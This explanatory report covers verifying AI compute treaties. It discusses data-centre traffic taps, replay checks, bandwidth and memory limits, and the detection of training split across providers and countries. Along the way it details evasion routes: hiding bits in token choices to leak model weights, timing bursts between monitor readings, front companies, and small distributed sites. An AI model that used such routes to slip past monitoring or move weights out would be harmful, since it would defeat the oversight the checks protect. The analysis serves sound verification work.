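4. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also encode a message.
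5. The verifier's processor hashes the contents in groups of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. On the way, they pass through a relay that the prover controls. The relay sends them on with its own laser and timing, which removes any signal hidden in the light.
6. Optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The prover recalculates the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving, and the verifier checks that the relay didn't alter them.
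7. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover supplies the original data to a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have secured, which repeats the declared work and compares the results.

A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, so that the light from one continues down both. It has no electronics to tamper with, and either side can inspect it under a microscope.

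To answer a challenge, the prover has to know which requests each hash covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and the provider sends a reply of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash then covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second, so the cluster has to rerun both requests to reproduce that hash.

Hashing each token separately would be unsafe for the prover. A model typically chooses from about 200,000 tokens, so the verifier could hash all of them in advance and look up the replies. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip, making 200 trillion guesses a second, could work out any meaningful passage of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing many packets together.

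### Storage and cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the provider of a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. Most of this is formatting, because chat services often add about 200 bytes of it to every token. The verifier would have to store another 200 petabytes of hashes. At early-2026 prices, bare hard drives for the provider's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Under the same assumptions, the 5,000 chips in C would require 63 petabytes, at about €1.1 million. Sending ten tokens at a time would cut these figures by almost nine-tenths.

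Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months, with the parts costing less than the labour. By their figures, a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash all the traffic from a data centre with 100,000 GPUs. That data centre would send about 320,000 megabits a second, but so far they have run only a software simulation, which handled 39 megabits a second. Their cost estimate leaves out the guards and inspectors who would make sure no cable bypasses the gateway, and who could easily cost more than the device.

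### What still gets through

The provider could leak information by faking hardware failures and choosing where a reply breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about one kilobit a day for 200,000 GPUs.

Cheating servers can leak much more data through the choice of words in ordinary replies. Even with the checks that Rinberg and colleagues designed, rounding differences leave room to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The 5,000 chips in C would need about three months. The gateway doesn't limit incoming hidden messages, since users can write whatever they like.

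The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving, not to stop the work. The provider in C could train an undeclared model on idle chips, and the outside traffic would look normal. Keeping the weights inside the building would prevent the provider from using the model elsewhere, but the provider could still send out the model's answer to a single question, which might take only a few thousand bits. Cankaya and colleagues therefore call for further checks on how the chips inside are used.

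### Taps between the chips

Taps can also go inside the data centre. The system overview suggests dividing the chips used for inference into pods of a few hundred, each with its own tap. Chips in the same pod can exchange data freely, and the tap records the requests, replies and files that enter or leave the pod.

Training is harder to divide because thousands of chips work on one model. The verifier must either treat the whole cluster as a single pod or tap the links between the chips, which carry so much data that the taps would probably have to record random samples. A splitter also weakens the light signal, and it is not yet clear whether the fastest links would still work. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing this.

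### Limiting bandwidth

A verifier can also limit the amount of data passing between servers without reading any of it, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model requires roughly 100,000 times as much communication between servers as running it.

They tested the idea on two servers with two A100 GPUs each.

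| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes a second |
| Low-communication training (DiLoCo) | Usually none, with bursts of 0.15–0.2 gigabytes a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 megabytes a second |
| Generating text | About 0.01 megabytes a second |

In these tests, training exceeded a limit of one megabyte a second, while inference stayed below it except when loading a model at the start. DiLoCo is a method in which each server trains by itself for many steps and then merges its results with the others'. Merging every 500 steps cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts still exceeded the limit. If the limit were a hard cap, sending 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours.

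The monitor was ordinary software on the prover's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivial to spoof. It also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so a cheater could send short bursts between readings without being detected until the total passed an hourly limit of two gigabytes. A secure version would need a separate device on each cable. The tests used small models, and better low-communication training methods might stay under the limit.

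Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes two more obstacles to training. Each pod would have only enough memory to run today's largest models, and training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. A router would also send each request to a random pod, so pods couldn't reliably pass work to one another. The company estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's would take at least 350 times the normal amount of GPU time. That estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis, and nobody had built or attacked the system when Lucid Computing published the design. The design gives weaker protection against training smaller models. Developers would also have to move web browsing and other tools out of the pods.

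Any bandwidth limit leaves a serious gap for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a strategy that the provider in C could use. The provider's 5,000 declared chips would generate answers and send the best ones to about 250 chips at a secret site, which would update the weights. The updated weights would then have to return to C. At 100 kilobytes a second, a three-gigabyte part of a model would arrive in about eight hours, which may be soon enough.

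The same essay concludes that simple limits would hardly slow such training, and names three measures that probably would, each by itself:

- accounting for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes
- replaying outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data.

Its author knew of no prototype that had reached any of these thresholds. Rinberg and colleagues' checks leave up to 0.5%, which is fifty times the limit. In a later note, the same author thought the first and third measures would probably work.

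### Challenging the memory

A memory challenge tests what a machine is storing. The verifier fills the memory with random data, then asks for the contents of random locations within a strict time limit. If the provider has deleted some of the data to make room for a hidden model, it has to fetch that data from somewhere else, which takes longer. According to the system overview, reading from a server's own memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, compared with one or two microseconds from another server and about three from a very fast solid-state drive. Monfared and colleagues also time a machine's answers, but they do it to measure how busy a chip is.

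Filling the memory erases whatever was there before, including any hidden weights. The provider then reloads the declared model. According to the system overview, this should take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its drives, which is too slow to repeat every few minutes.

The wipe also has to be thorough, because a one-gigabyte model occupies only about 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 GPUs with 192 gigabytes each. By the usual sampling formula, the verifier needs almost 60,000 random challenges for a 95% chance of finding a gap that small. A computer could generate those challenges quickly, but the verifier would also have to know exactly how much memory the rack contains, including any that the firmware conceals. According to the system overview, no one has yet shown that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

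### Sealing the machines

Taps and bandwidth limits work only if the machines have no other way to communicate. A provider could make its servers send signals by radio, through the power lines, or as sound or heat. Somebody could also carry a drive out of the building.

The system overview recommends reducing these hidden channels to less than a kilobit a second instead of trying to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a page of text would take about 16 seconds. The defences include metal shielding, filters on the power supply, and transmitters that mask hidden signals with noise. The verifier would also install radio and sound sensors that could transmit only an alarm.

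Tamper-evident enclosures around the servers would show whether anyone had opened a machine or added a transmitter. TamperSec is one company working on them for AI hardware. Governments already use shielded rooms to protect secrets, but these are too expensive and slow to build for large data centres, and workers assemble the best power filters mostly by hand. The overview therefore assumes that tamper-evident enclosures will be combined with continuous monitoring by cameras, sensors or guards.

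### Building and siting a trusted cluster

The trusted cluster that replays the sampled records poses the same trust problem as the gateway, and it also has to handle readable data. The system overview proposes putting at least three separate computer systems in a sealed room: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. They should differ in hardware and software. Each receives the same data and repeats the same work, and a result leaves the room only if all the systems agree.

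Fast AI chips are too complicated for anyone to vouch for completely, so each system would consist of a fast chip and a small, simple computer. The simple computer gives the chip the inputs but not the output that the prover claims, then compares the chip's result with that claim. A corrupted chip can't fake a match because it never receives the claimed output.

One-way optical links would carry the verifier's challenges in, and as little information as possible would leave the room, perhaps only the hash of a record that broke the rules. D's computer could still leak information by disagreeing on purpose, since each deliberate fault can convey one bit. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

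Two systems from nuclear arms control, TRIS and CIVET, provide precedents. In each, a computer analyses radiation measurements from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes. Replaying a large model is much more complicated, but the cluster used for it might fill only three racks, so both sides could guard it far more strictly than a whole data centre.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes two simpler arrangements. Either the prover's computers repeat the work in an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier's computers repeat it in an enclosure that the prover controls. Its third option is zero-knowledge proofs.

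The system overview's preferred design puts a cluster in each of the prover's data centres, so that confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. However, each additional cluster is another place from which secrets might leak. A few shared sites would be easier to guard, but the provider would have to send them weights and users' conversations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) combines simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a separate "mutually verified data center".

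If the cluster were in C, D would have to keep its own people there to watch it. A site in a neutral country would make D less dependent on C's government, but it would expose the developer to another state's laws and spies.

### Can the replay be exact?

Replay is most useful when it gives exactly the same output as the original run. One objection is that an exact match depends on the whole software stack, including the mathematical libraries, the compiler and any custom code. An update or a single unpredictable component can change the output. Providers would have to freeze their software or keep retesting it, and might move important work to unmonitored chips to avoid the trouble. Lucid Computing, which is developing a competing method, warns that developers would have to redesign their models and the software around them.

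Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, offers evidence that the burden is smaller for inference. He found that two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, give identical results at full speed under identical conditions, except when they use operations that add the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish. The provider therefore has to avoid those operations and record the type of GPU, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the batch size, which is the only one of these conditions that changes from moment to moment.

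Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs without using those GPUs, so a trusted cluster might not need a matching set of every provider's chips. But he demonstrated the program on a model with only four billion parameters and didn't optimise it for speed. Cankaya and colleagues cite better evidence that exact results are practical at scale. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that its large V4 model runs on fully deterministic software with little loss of speed.

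This does not solve the problem for training, where each step depends on the one before and small differences carry forward. The system overview proposes replaying training steps too, but so far only inference has been replayed exactly. A verifier could begin with inference and examine finished models by other means. It could also accept inexact replay, as *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* does. That design measures how well permitted work predicts each output and counts only the unpredictable part as room for hidden data.

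Even exact replay would produce some false alarms. A mismatch might come from cheating, a memory error or a fault in the checking software. If honest replays failed once in 10,000 times, a verifier making 3,200 checks a day would get a false alarm about every three days. Real cheating could be mistaken for one of these, especially if the verifier was used to dismissing them. The system overview says both sides must agree on how to investigate a mismatch until they can attribute it to either an error or a person, but it doesn't work out the procedure.

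### Do both sides need to trust the same chip?

The system overview recommends giving much lower priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, and even an electron microscope can barely detect the change. According to the overview, arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

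Supporters of the flexHEG design hope that joint reviews, factory inspections and duplicate processors can overcome this. A trusted processor beside each AI chip could monitor the work itself, including hidden work that sends nothing outside, whereas taps capture only traffic and need guards for as long as the agreement lasts. But taps can go into existing data centres, and the overview calls for a system that countries could install within weeks or months. Countries could start with taps and add trusted processors later if anyone manages to build them.

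Even without a shared chip, each side still needs a processor that it trusts. The overview counts any processor as untrusted unless the country relying on it made and assembled it at home. Few countries can do that for advanced chips, and D may not be one of them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest programmable chips, whose owner sets the circuit after manufacture, so that a saboteur at the factory doesn't know what to attack. D might still have to borrow an ally's equipment and trust that ally.

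### Which parts exist?

Most published prototypes cover a single part of the system. Stock exchanges already record trading with commercial taps, including 60 in Frankfurt, but a rival state is a much more capable opponent than a dishonest trader.

| Part | Built or tested by late 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products, and AI prototypes by Amodo Design and Ulyssean | Attack tests at the level of a hostile state |
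| Active warden | A version on a programmable switch, by researchers at Rice University | A version with its logic fixed in hardware |
| Complete gateway | A design and a slow software simulation | A hardware demonstration |
| Bandwidth limits | Sarbakysh and Moskvin's software on four GPUs, and a prototype limiter by Amodo Design | Secure tests on a large working cluster |
| Exact replay | Cankaya's program for several Nvidia GPUs | Speed, large models and training |
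| Memory challenges | Early wiping experiments by Amodo Design | Fast wipes, and proof that servers can't answer for one another |
| Trusted cluster | Simpler systems for inspecting nuclear warheads | A version that can replay AI work |
| Sealed enclosures | Shielded rooms for government secrets | Mass-produced enclosures and power filters for data centres |

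## What if the work is split among providers in several countries?

The checks described so far examine one data centre at a time, which gives a dishonest developer a reason to use several. Compute structuring means splitting or reshaping workloads so that each part escapes a rule that the whole would trigger. It is similar to breaking a large bank payment into small ones to stay below a reporting limit.

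Suppose the developer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days from each of four providers, in countries B, E, F and G. At 40% utilisation, the accounting formula gives about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP per rental and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. If the rule sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, each rental is less than a third of it, and four honest providers would have nothing to report. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, all four rentals would have to be reported, and the developer would need to split the work into at least 13 rentals to stay under it. But a lower threshold also covers more customers who have nothing to hide.

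### Adding up the parts

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a method for finding such splits and considers three forms of structuring. In the sequential form, the developer trains at one provider after another, moving the partly trained weights each time, and the example takes 360 days. In the parallel form, chips at all four providers train copies of the model at once and exchange updates, and the example takes 90 days. In the third form, masking, the developer disguises the training as something else, such as inference or a weather simulation.

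The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. Each provider knows its customers, measures their computation and network traffic, and reports large workloads to the other providers or to a central body.

1. Each provider compares every workload with three limits: total computation, speed in FLOP per second, and bandwidth between servers. A workload above all three counts as training, and one above any of them as potential training.
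2. The limit on total computation is far below the legal threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP when the law says 10²⁶, so that the parts of a split run still show up.
3. For each customer, the central body adds up the flagged workloads that ran one after another.
4. It also adds up flagged workloads that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then combines the two kinds.
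5. If a total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is enough to train a frontier model within three to four years, inspectors take a closer look.

Seferis and Fist argue that a developer can't evade this method by splitting the work sequentially, because the parts add up to the same total as the whole. They argue that masking also fails, because a developer can add fake activity to a training run but can't remove the computation it needs, and that parallel splitting works only if the parts barely communicate. They base these arguments on their assumptions and did not test them on real workloads.

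The speed limit is equivalent to about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation, which would take three years to do 10²⁶ FLOP. Each of the four rentals is well above that, so each provider could flag its own part without help from the others. But the limit would also flag every other customer who trains on more than 2,700 chips, including those who never approach the legal threshold. Seferis and Fist accept these extra inspections because few companies train on that scale. If the developer split the work into 15 or more smaller rentals, it could stay under the speed limit in each, and only the combined total would reveal the run.

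### When the providers answer to different governments

The method starts from a list of one customer's workloads. If the developer rents through a different front company in each country, the central body sees four separate customers and doesn't know to add their workloads together. A provider may also lie. If G's government wants the run to succeed, the provider there can report 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, and the central body can't detect this by checking the records from B, E and F.

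Seferis and Fist acknowledge that reporting across borders is mainly a political problem, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to coordinate. They suggest that providers might share information voluntarily before any international body exists. That seems plausible for providers in allied countries, but much less so for providers in rival countries.

Their method also relies on the developer being in a hurry. They regard a run that takes three years or more as effectively safe, because the rest of the field will have moved on. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives a formula for the longest training run worth doing:

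*T* = 1 ÷ (*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates, *T* is about four and a half months, because a developer who waited and started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer run. If a treaty cut growth to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, *T* would rise to 740 days. A treaty that succeeds in slowing AI therefore gives cheaters more time, and a speed limit suited to today's market would have to be stricter under the treaty.

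### Training with little communication

Parallel splitting used to be impractical because the copies of a model had to exchange updates after every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over ordinary internet connections would take 5,000 years.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, calculate how much time methods such as DiLoCo can save by exchanging updates less often. Suppose a training step takes 4 seconds and an exchange over the internet takes 60. If the copies of the model exchange updates after every step, the chips work for only 4 of every 64 seconds, or 6% of the time. With an exchange every 500 steps, the chips work 97% of the time. The copies diverge between exchanges, but merging them reduces quality only slightly.

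Compression reduces the traffic further. In the run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so each group of 4,096 took 896 bits, a 146-fold reduction from the 131,072 needed to send all the changes as 32-bit numbers. Each participant kept what it left out and added it to later updates.

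With the same compression, one update to a 405-billion-parameter model would take up about 11 gigabytes. If each of the four providers' clusters sent an update every 38 minutes, the interval in an earlier training run over the internet called INTELLECT-1, it would average about 39 megabits a second. Serving a chatbot from 10,000 chips would send about 32,000 megabits a second, by Cankaya and colleagues' figures for the gateway. Nobody has shown that a model of this size trains well with so little communication, but the comparison suggests that traffic volume alone may not be enough to detect a split run.

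Seferis and Fist gave two other reasons why such exchanges should be detectable: they happen at regular intervals, and a training run normally has no reason to exchange data with the outside world. Kryś and colleagues reply that developers can delay exchanges to blur the pattern. And large companies now train across several sites for ordinary commercial reasons, so traffic between two training clusters is no longer suspicious in itself.

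### The largest runs across distant sites

The main commercial reason to split work between data centres is electricity. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to connect sites in different regions. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data centre, though neither company has published the distances between the sites.

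Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes them as part of a network that supports a single training job, but doesn't name a model. NVIDIA reports training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres about 1,000 km apart. With roughly 3,000 GPUs in total, training ran at over 96% of its single-site speed.

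These companies can afford fast private links, but Google DeepMind has shown that slower ones can be enough. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions with connections of 2–5 gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. The new method also lets different generations of chips work on the same model.

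Covenant-72B is the largest completed training run over the ordinary internet for which there are detailed results. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join. Lidin and colleagues trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. It performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text.

Two projects report larger models, but neither amounts to a larger training run. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes training a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 GPUs in five American data centres. The team stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so the run used about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a seven-hundredth of Covenant's. In *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training*, 0G promotes a framework that it says scaled to 107 billion parameters in 2025, but presents this as a demonstration of a method,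 not a finished model.

Covenant's total is about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ threshold and a two-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, so training over the internet is much closer to the fixed legal limits than to the frontier.

### What it would cost to stay small

Rahman estimates how far a determined evader could go. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed a treaty that would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. His simulated evader keeps each site below that size, connects the sites by 100-megabit internet links and trains for up to two years. The model starts from the raw computation and multiplies it by an efficiency factor

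η = η(interval) × η(compression) × η(copies).

Infrequent exchanges reduce the useful computation by about 2–10%, and compression reduces it by about 1%. Averaging many copies usually reduces it much more and can leave as little as 15% of it. Rahman compares the copies to people descending parallel valleys, whose average position may be on the hill between them. More is lost when one copy is too large for a single site and has to be spread over several.

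Small sites also have little memory, so the evader may have to train a smaller model on more data than is ideal. Rahman therefore makes a second adjustment, converting the compute used into the amount that a well-planned run in one place would need to train a model of the same quality.

| Compute after efficiency losses | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute for the same quality at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
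| About 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed threshold and produce models as capable as today's frontier. The table supports the claim about thresholds better than the claim about capability. For $3.8 billion, the evader gets a model that a normal run could match with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 1/45 of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

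The larger figures are also uncertain. Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. He assumed that the evader has tens of trillions of words of fresh training data. However, he checked the simulator against Covenant-72B, which performed better than several of his assumptions implied.

The developer with four rentals has a much easier task than Rahman's evader. It needs to combine only four copies, each on 10,000 chips with plenty of memory, and data centres have faster connections than homes. NVIDIA's result suggests that splitting the work between a few well-connected sites reduces efficiency only slightly.

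Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private developers and against states.

| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
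| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |

Rahman recommends all of them except the two that target the internet. Bandwidth limits would have to apply to everyone's home connection, and encrypted training traffic is easy to disguise. In his own judgement, nothing on the list rates higher than medium against a state.

MIRI's treaty originally defined a cluster's size only by its speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site full of them could train a much larger model and still escape registration. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) closes this gap by adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. Evaders would then need about five times as many sites. MIRI says this nearly doubles their costs, while Rahman's paper gives an increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

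More sites mean more technicians who might talk and more places for inspectors to find. But finding one site may not be enough, because its owner can deny any connection to the others, and training with newer methods continues when a site drops out. Rahman therefore recommends coordinated inspections of all the suspected sites. If the sites are in four countries, four governments would have to keep the plan secret and act together.

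### What the providers would have to share

No provider in the example can see that the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To find out, they would have to pool four kinds of information.

| Information | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and beneficial owners | Whether the rentals belong together | Front companies with different owners on paper |
| Start and end times | Whether the workloads ran in sequence or in parallel | Coincidences between unrelated customers |
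| Chips and hours, or FLOP | Whether the total exceeds the threshold | Work at providers that don't report |
| Outside addresses and traffic volumes | Whether the clusters exchanged data | Exchanges through an intermediary |

Traffic records could expose front companies. If two supposedly unrelated customers in B and E exchange gigabytes of data every 38 minutes, the providers have a reason to ask what they are doing. Kryś and colleagues also suggest checking how much data is exchanged and which internet addresses are involved, but warn that this will be difficult unless providers share information.

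But the clusters don't have to communicate directly. In the Covenant run, participants uploaded their updates to a commercial storage service and downloaded each other's updates from it. Each provider's records would show a customer using a storage company that many other customers also use, so the storage company would have to take part in the verification scheme too.

Providers won't want to give their customer lists to competitors, and some laws may forbid it. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing names with customer identifiers. Simple hashes of company names would offer little protection, because few companies rent 10,000 chips and anyone could hash all their names and compare the results.

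A better technique is private set intersection, which finds the entries that several lists have in common without revealing the others. In one version, each provider turns its customers' identifiers into numbers and raises them to a secret power. Each list then passes through the other providers, which apply their own secret powers. The same customer ends up as the same number on every list because the order of the powers doesn't matter: (*x*³)⁵ equals (*x*⁵)³. In practice, the providers use very large numbers and a type of arithmetic that make it infeasible to work back to *x*.

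The providers can then add up a matching customer's FLOP without revealing how much each one supplied. The provider in B, which supplied 31 × 10²⁴ FLOP, splits the 31 into four random pieces, such as 50, −27, 20 and −12. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other three providers, which split and share their own figures in the same way. Each provider announces the sum of the pieces it holds, and the four sums add up to 124, so the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

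Private matching limits disclosure but doesn't verify the inputs, so a provider can still leave out a customer or understate its use. The identifiers also have to match exactly, so the providers would need to agree on one, such as the beneficial owner's passport number. A front company with a false owner would still escape detection.

### When one country stays out

Suppose G doesn't join the scheme. Even if the other three providers match the customer perfectly, their total is about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the threshold, so there is no inspection.

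The participants could lower their threshold to allow for unseen work. Halving it to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in line with the safety margin Baker and colleagues suggest, would catch this case. But if the developer moved 30,000 of its 40,000 chips to G, the visible part would shrink to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To catch that, the participants would have to set the threshold so low that inspectors would investigate many lawful customers.

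The developer may not need the other providers. With only 10,000 H100s in G, it could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days, or 2.5 × 10²⁶ in Rahman's 740 days. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta holds the equivalent of 769,000 H100s, and a data centre of that size could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days at 40% utilisation.

How much a verification scheme loses when a country stays out depends mainly on how many chips that country has. The scheme could lose a country with only a few hundred chips and be little affected, but without the United States it would miss most of the world's AI compute.

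Participants can still watch for traffic to G. In a parallel run, the clusters in B, E and F have to keep exchanging updates with the one in G, directly or through an intermediary. If the developer instead finishes a sequential run in G, the weights cross the border only once. A file of 810 gigabytes, about the size of a 405-billion-parameter model, takes 18 hours to send at 100 megabits a second. After that, only G's provider can report what happens to the model.

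### Chips on nobody's list

A country can join the scheme and still contain chips that no provider reports, because someone smuggled them in, bought them second-hand or installed them in a secret data centre. The 40,000 chips in the example equal about 6% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China.

Large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimated Fairwater's capacity from satellite and drone images, the cooling equipment visible in them, company statements, and the efficiency and availability of chips. It estimated that the computers use 636 megawatts, or about 830 watts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 40,000 H100-equivalents in one building would need about 33 megawatts, which should show up in the electricity supply and probably in the cooling equipment. If a provider declares 10,000 chips, which need about 8 megawatts, but the building draws 16, a verifier can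 ask what uses the other 8.

Images can't show what the machines are doing, and they help little with small sites. Sixteen H100-equivalents would draw about 13 kilowatts, not much more than a home charger for an electric car. Rahman considers sites of this size undetectable from their heat or electricity use, so a verifier would have to rely on network monitoring and inspectors.

Sales records cover chips at sites of any size. A registry would record when the manufacturer sells each chip and when the chip changes hands or goes out of use. The verifier would then compare the chips sold with those that inspectors can find. Distributed training wastes computation, so an evader needs more chips than an ordinary developer and leaves more of them unaccounted for. Rahman also recommends financial investigations, since a private company would struggle to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips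 without anyone noticing.

The registry has to be very accurate. If it covers a million chips and 4% go untracked, those 40,000 are enough for the whole run in the example. Resale makes the count harder, because a chip may pass through several small traders before it disappears. Older chips sold before the registry existed remain useful to an evader, since a single run can now combine several generations of hardware. MIRI therefore wants countries to locate and begin tracking a very large share of existing chips on the day its proposed treaty takes effect. Each government would presumably do much of the counting on its own territory, and could leave some chips out.

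## Which governments can compel a check, and where do their laws conflict?

A government can order an inspection of chips on its own territory. Country D would find it harder to compel a check, because the training took place in country B, the model runs in country C and the developer's staff work in country A. If those countries don't cooperate, D needs legal authority over a company that has the evidence.

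Under international law, a state may often regulate conduct abroad that affects it, but its officials may not search a building or seize a server in another country without that country's consent. However, if the company that runs a data centre abroad also has staff, property or customers in the state, the state can order the company to produce the data centre's records. The company may then have to break one country's law to obey another's.

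### Five grounds for an order

Suppose an American company designed the chips, and the provider in C is the subsidiary of a parent company in another country, H.

| Ground | Who has it in the example | What that government can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | B and C | Search the buildings, seize machines and order staff to produce records | B has mostly records left once the training is over |
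| Provider's nationality | H | Order the parent company to produce its subsidiary's records | C's law may forbid the subsidiary to comply |
| Customer's nationality | A | Order the developer to hand over its transcript, weights and test results | The developer may not have the provider's logs |
| Market access | D | Fine the developer or block its service if it refuses a check | No hold over a company that sells nothing in D |
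| Control of exported chips | United States | Attach conditions to sales, penalise resellers and refuse further chips | Weak against a provider that has all the chips it needs or can buy them elsewhere |

D's only leverage is access to its market. The provider in B sells nothing in D, so D would have to press the developer to use its rental contract to obtain the provider's records. This works only while the developer values its customers in D more than keeping its secret.

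A company's nationality can mean where it is registered, where it has its headquarters, or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A developer can change its place of registration in a few days by setting up a new company. The ultimate parent's headquarters is a better test, but applying it requires tracing who owns the company.

### United States: from customer checks to chip controls

The 2024 proposal to require cloud providers to identify foreign customers came from a presidential order of October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to propose requiring reports on foreign customers who train large models that could be used for malicious hacking (Heim and Egan, 2023, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposal was still not final that March.

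A second attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country group. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rescission also removed the export classification for AI model weights. If A is the United States, the developer no longer has to consider that classification when it copies its weights to C.

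The document that ended the Diffusion Rule also introduced the broadest American control on rented computing so far. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a presidential order. Its main provisions are:

- A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre abroad that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is on the embargo list.
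- If a data centre begins such a service after it has received the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence.
- Data centres already providing such a service have 90 days to obtain a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the seller files certain reports.
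- Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt from the data centre rule.

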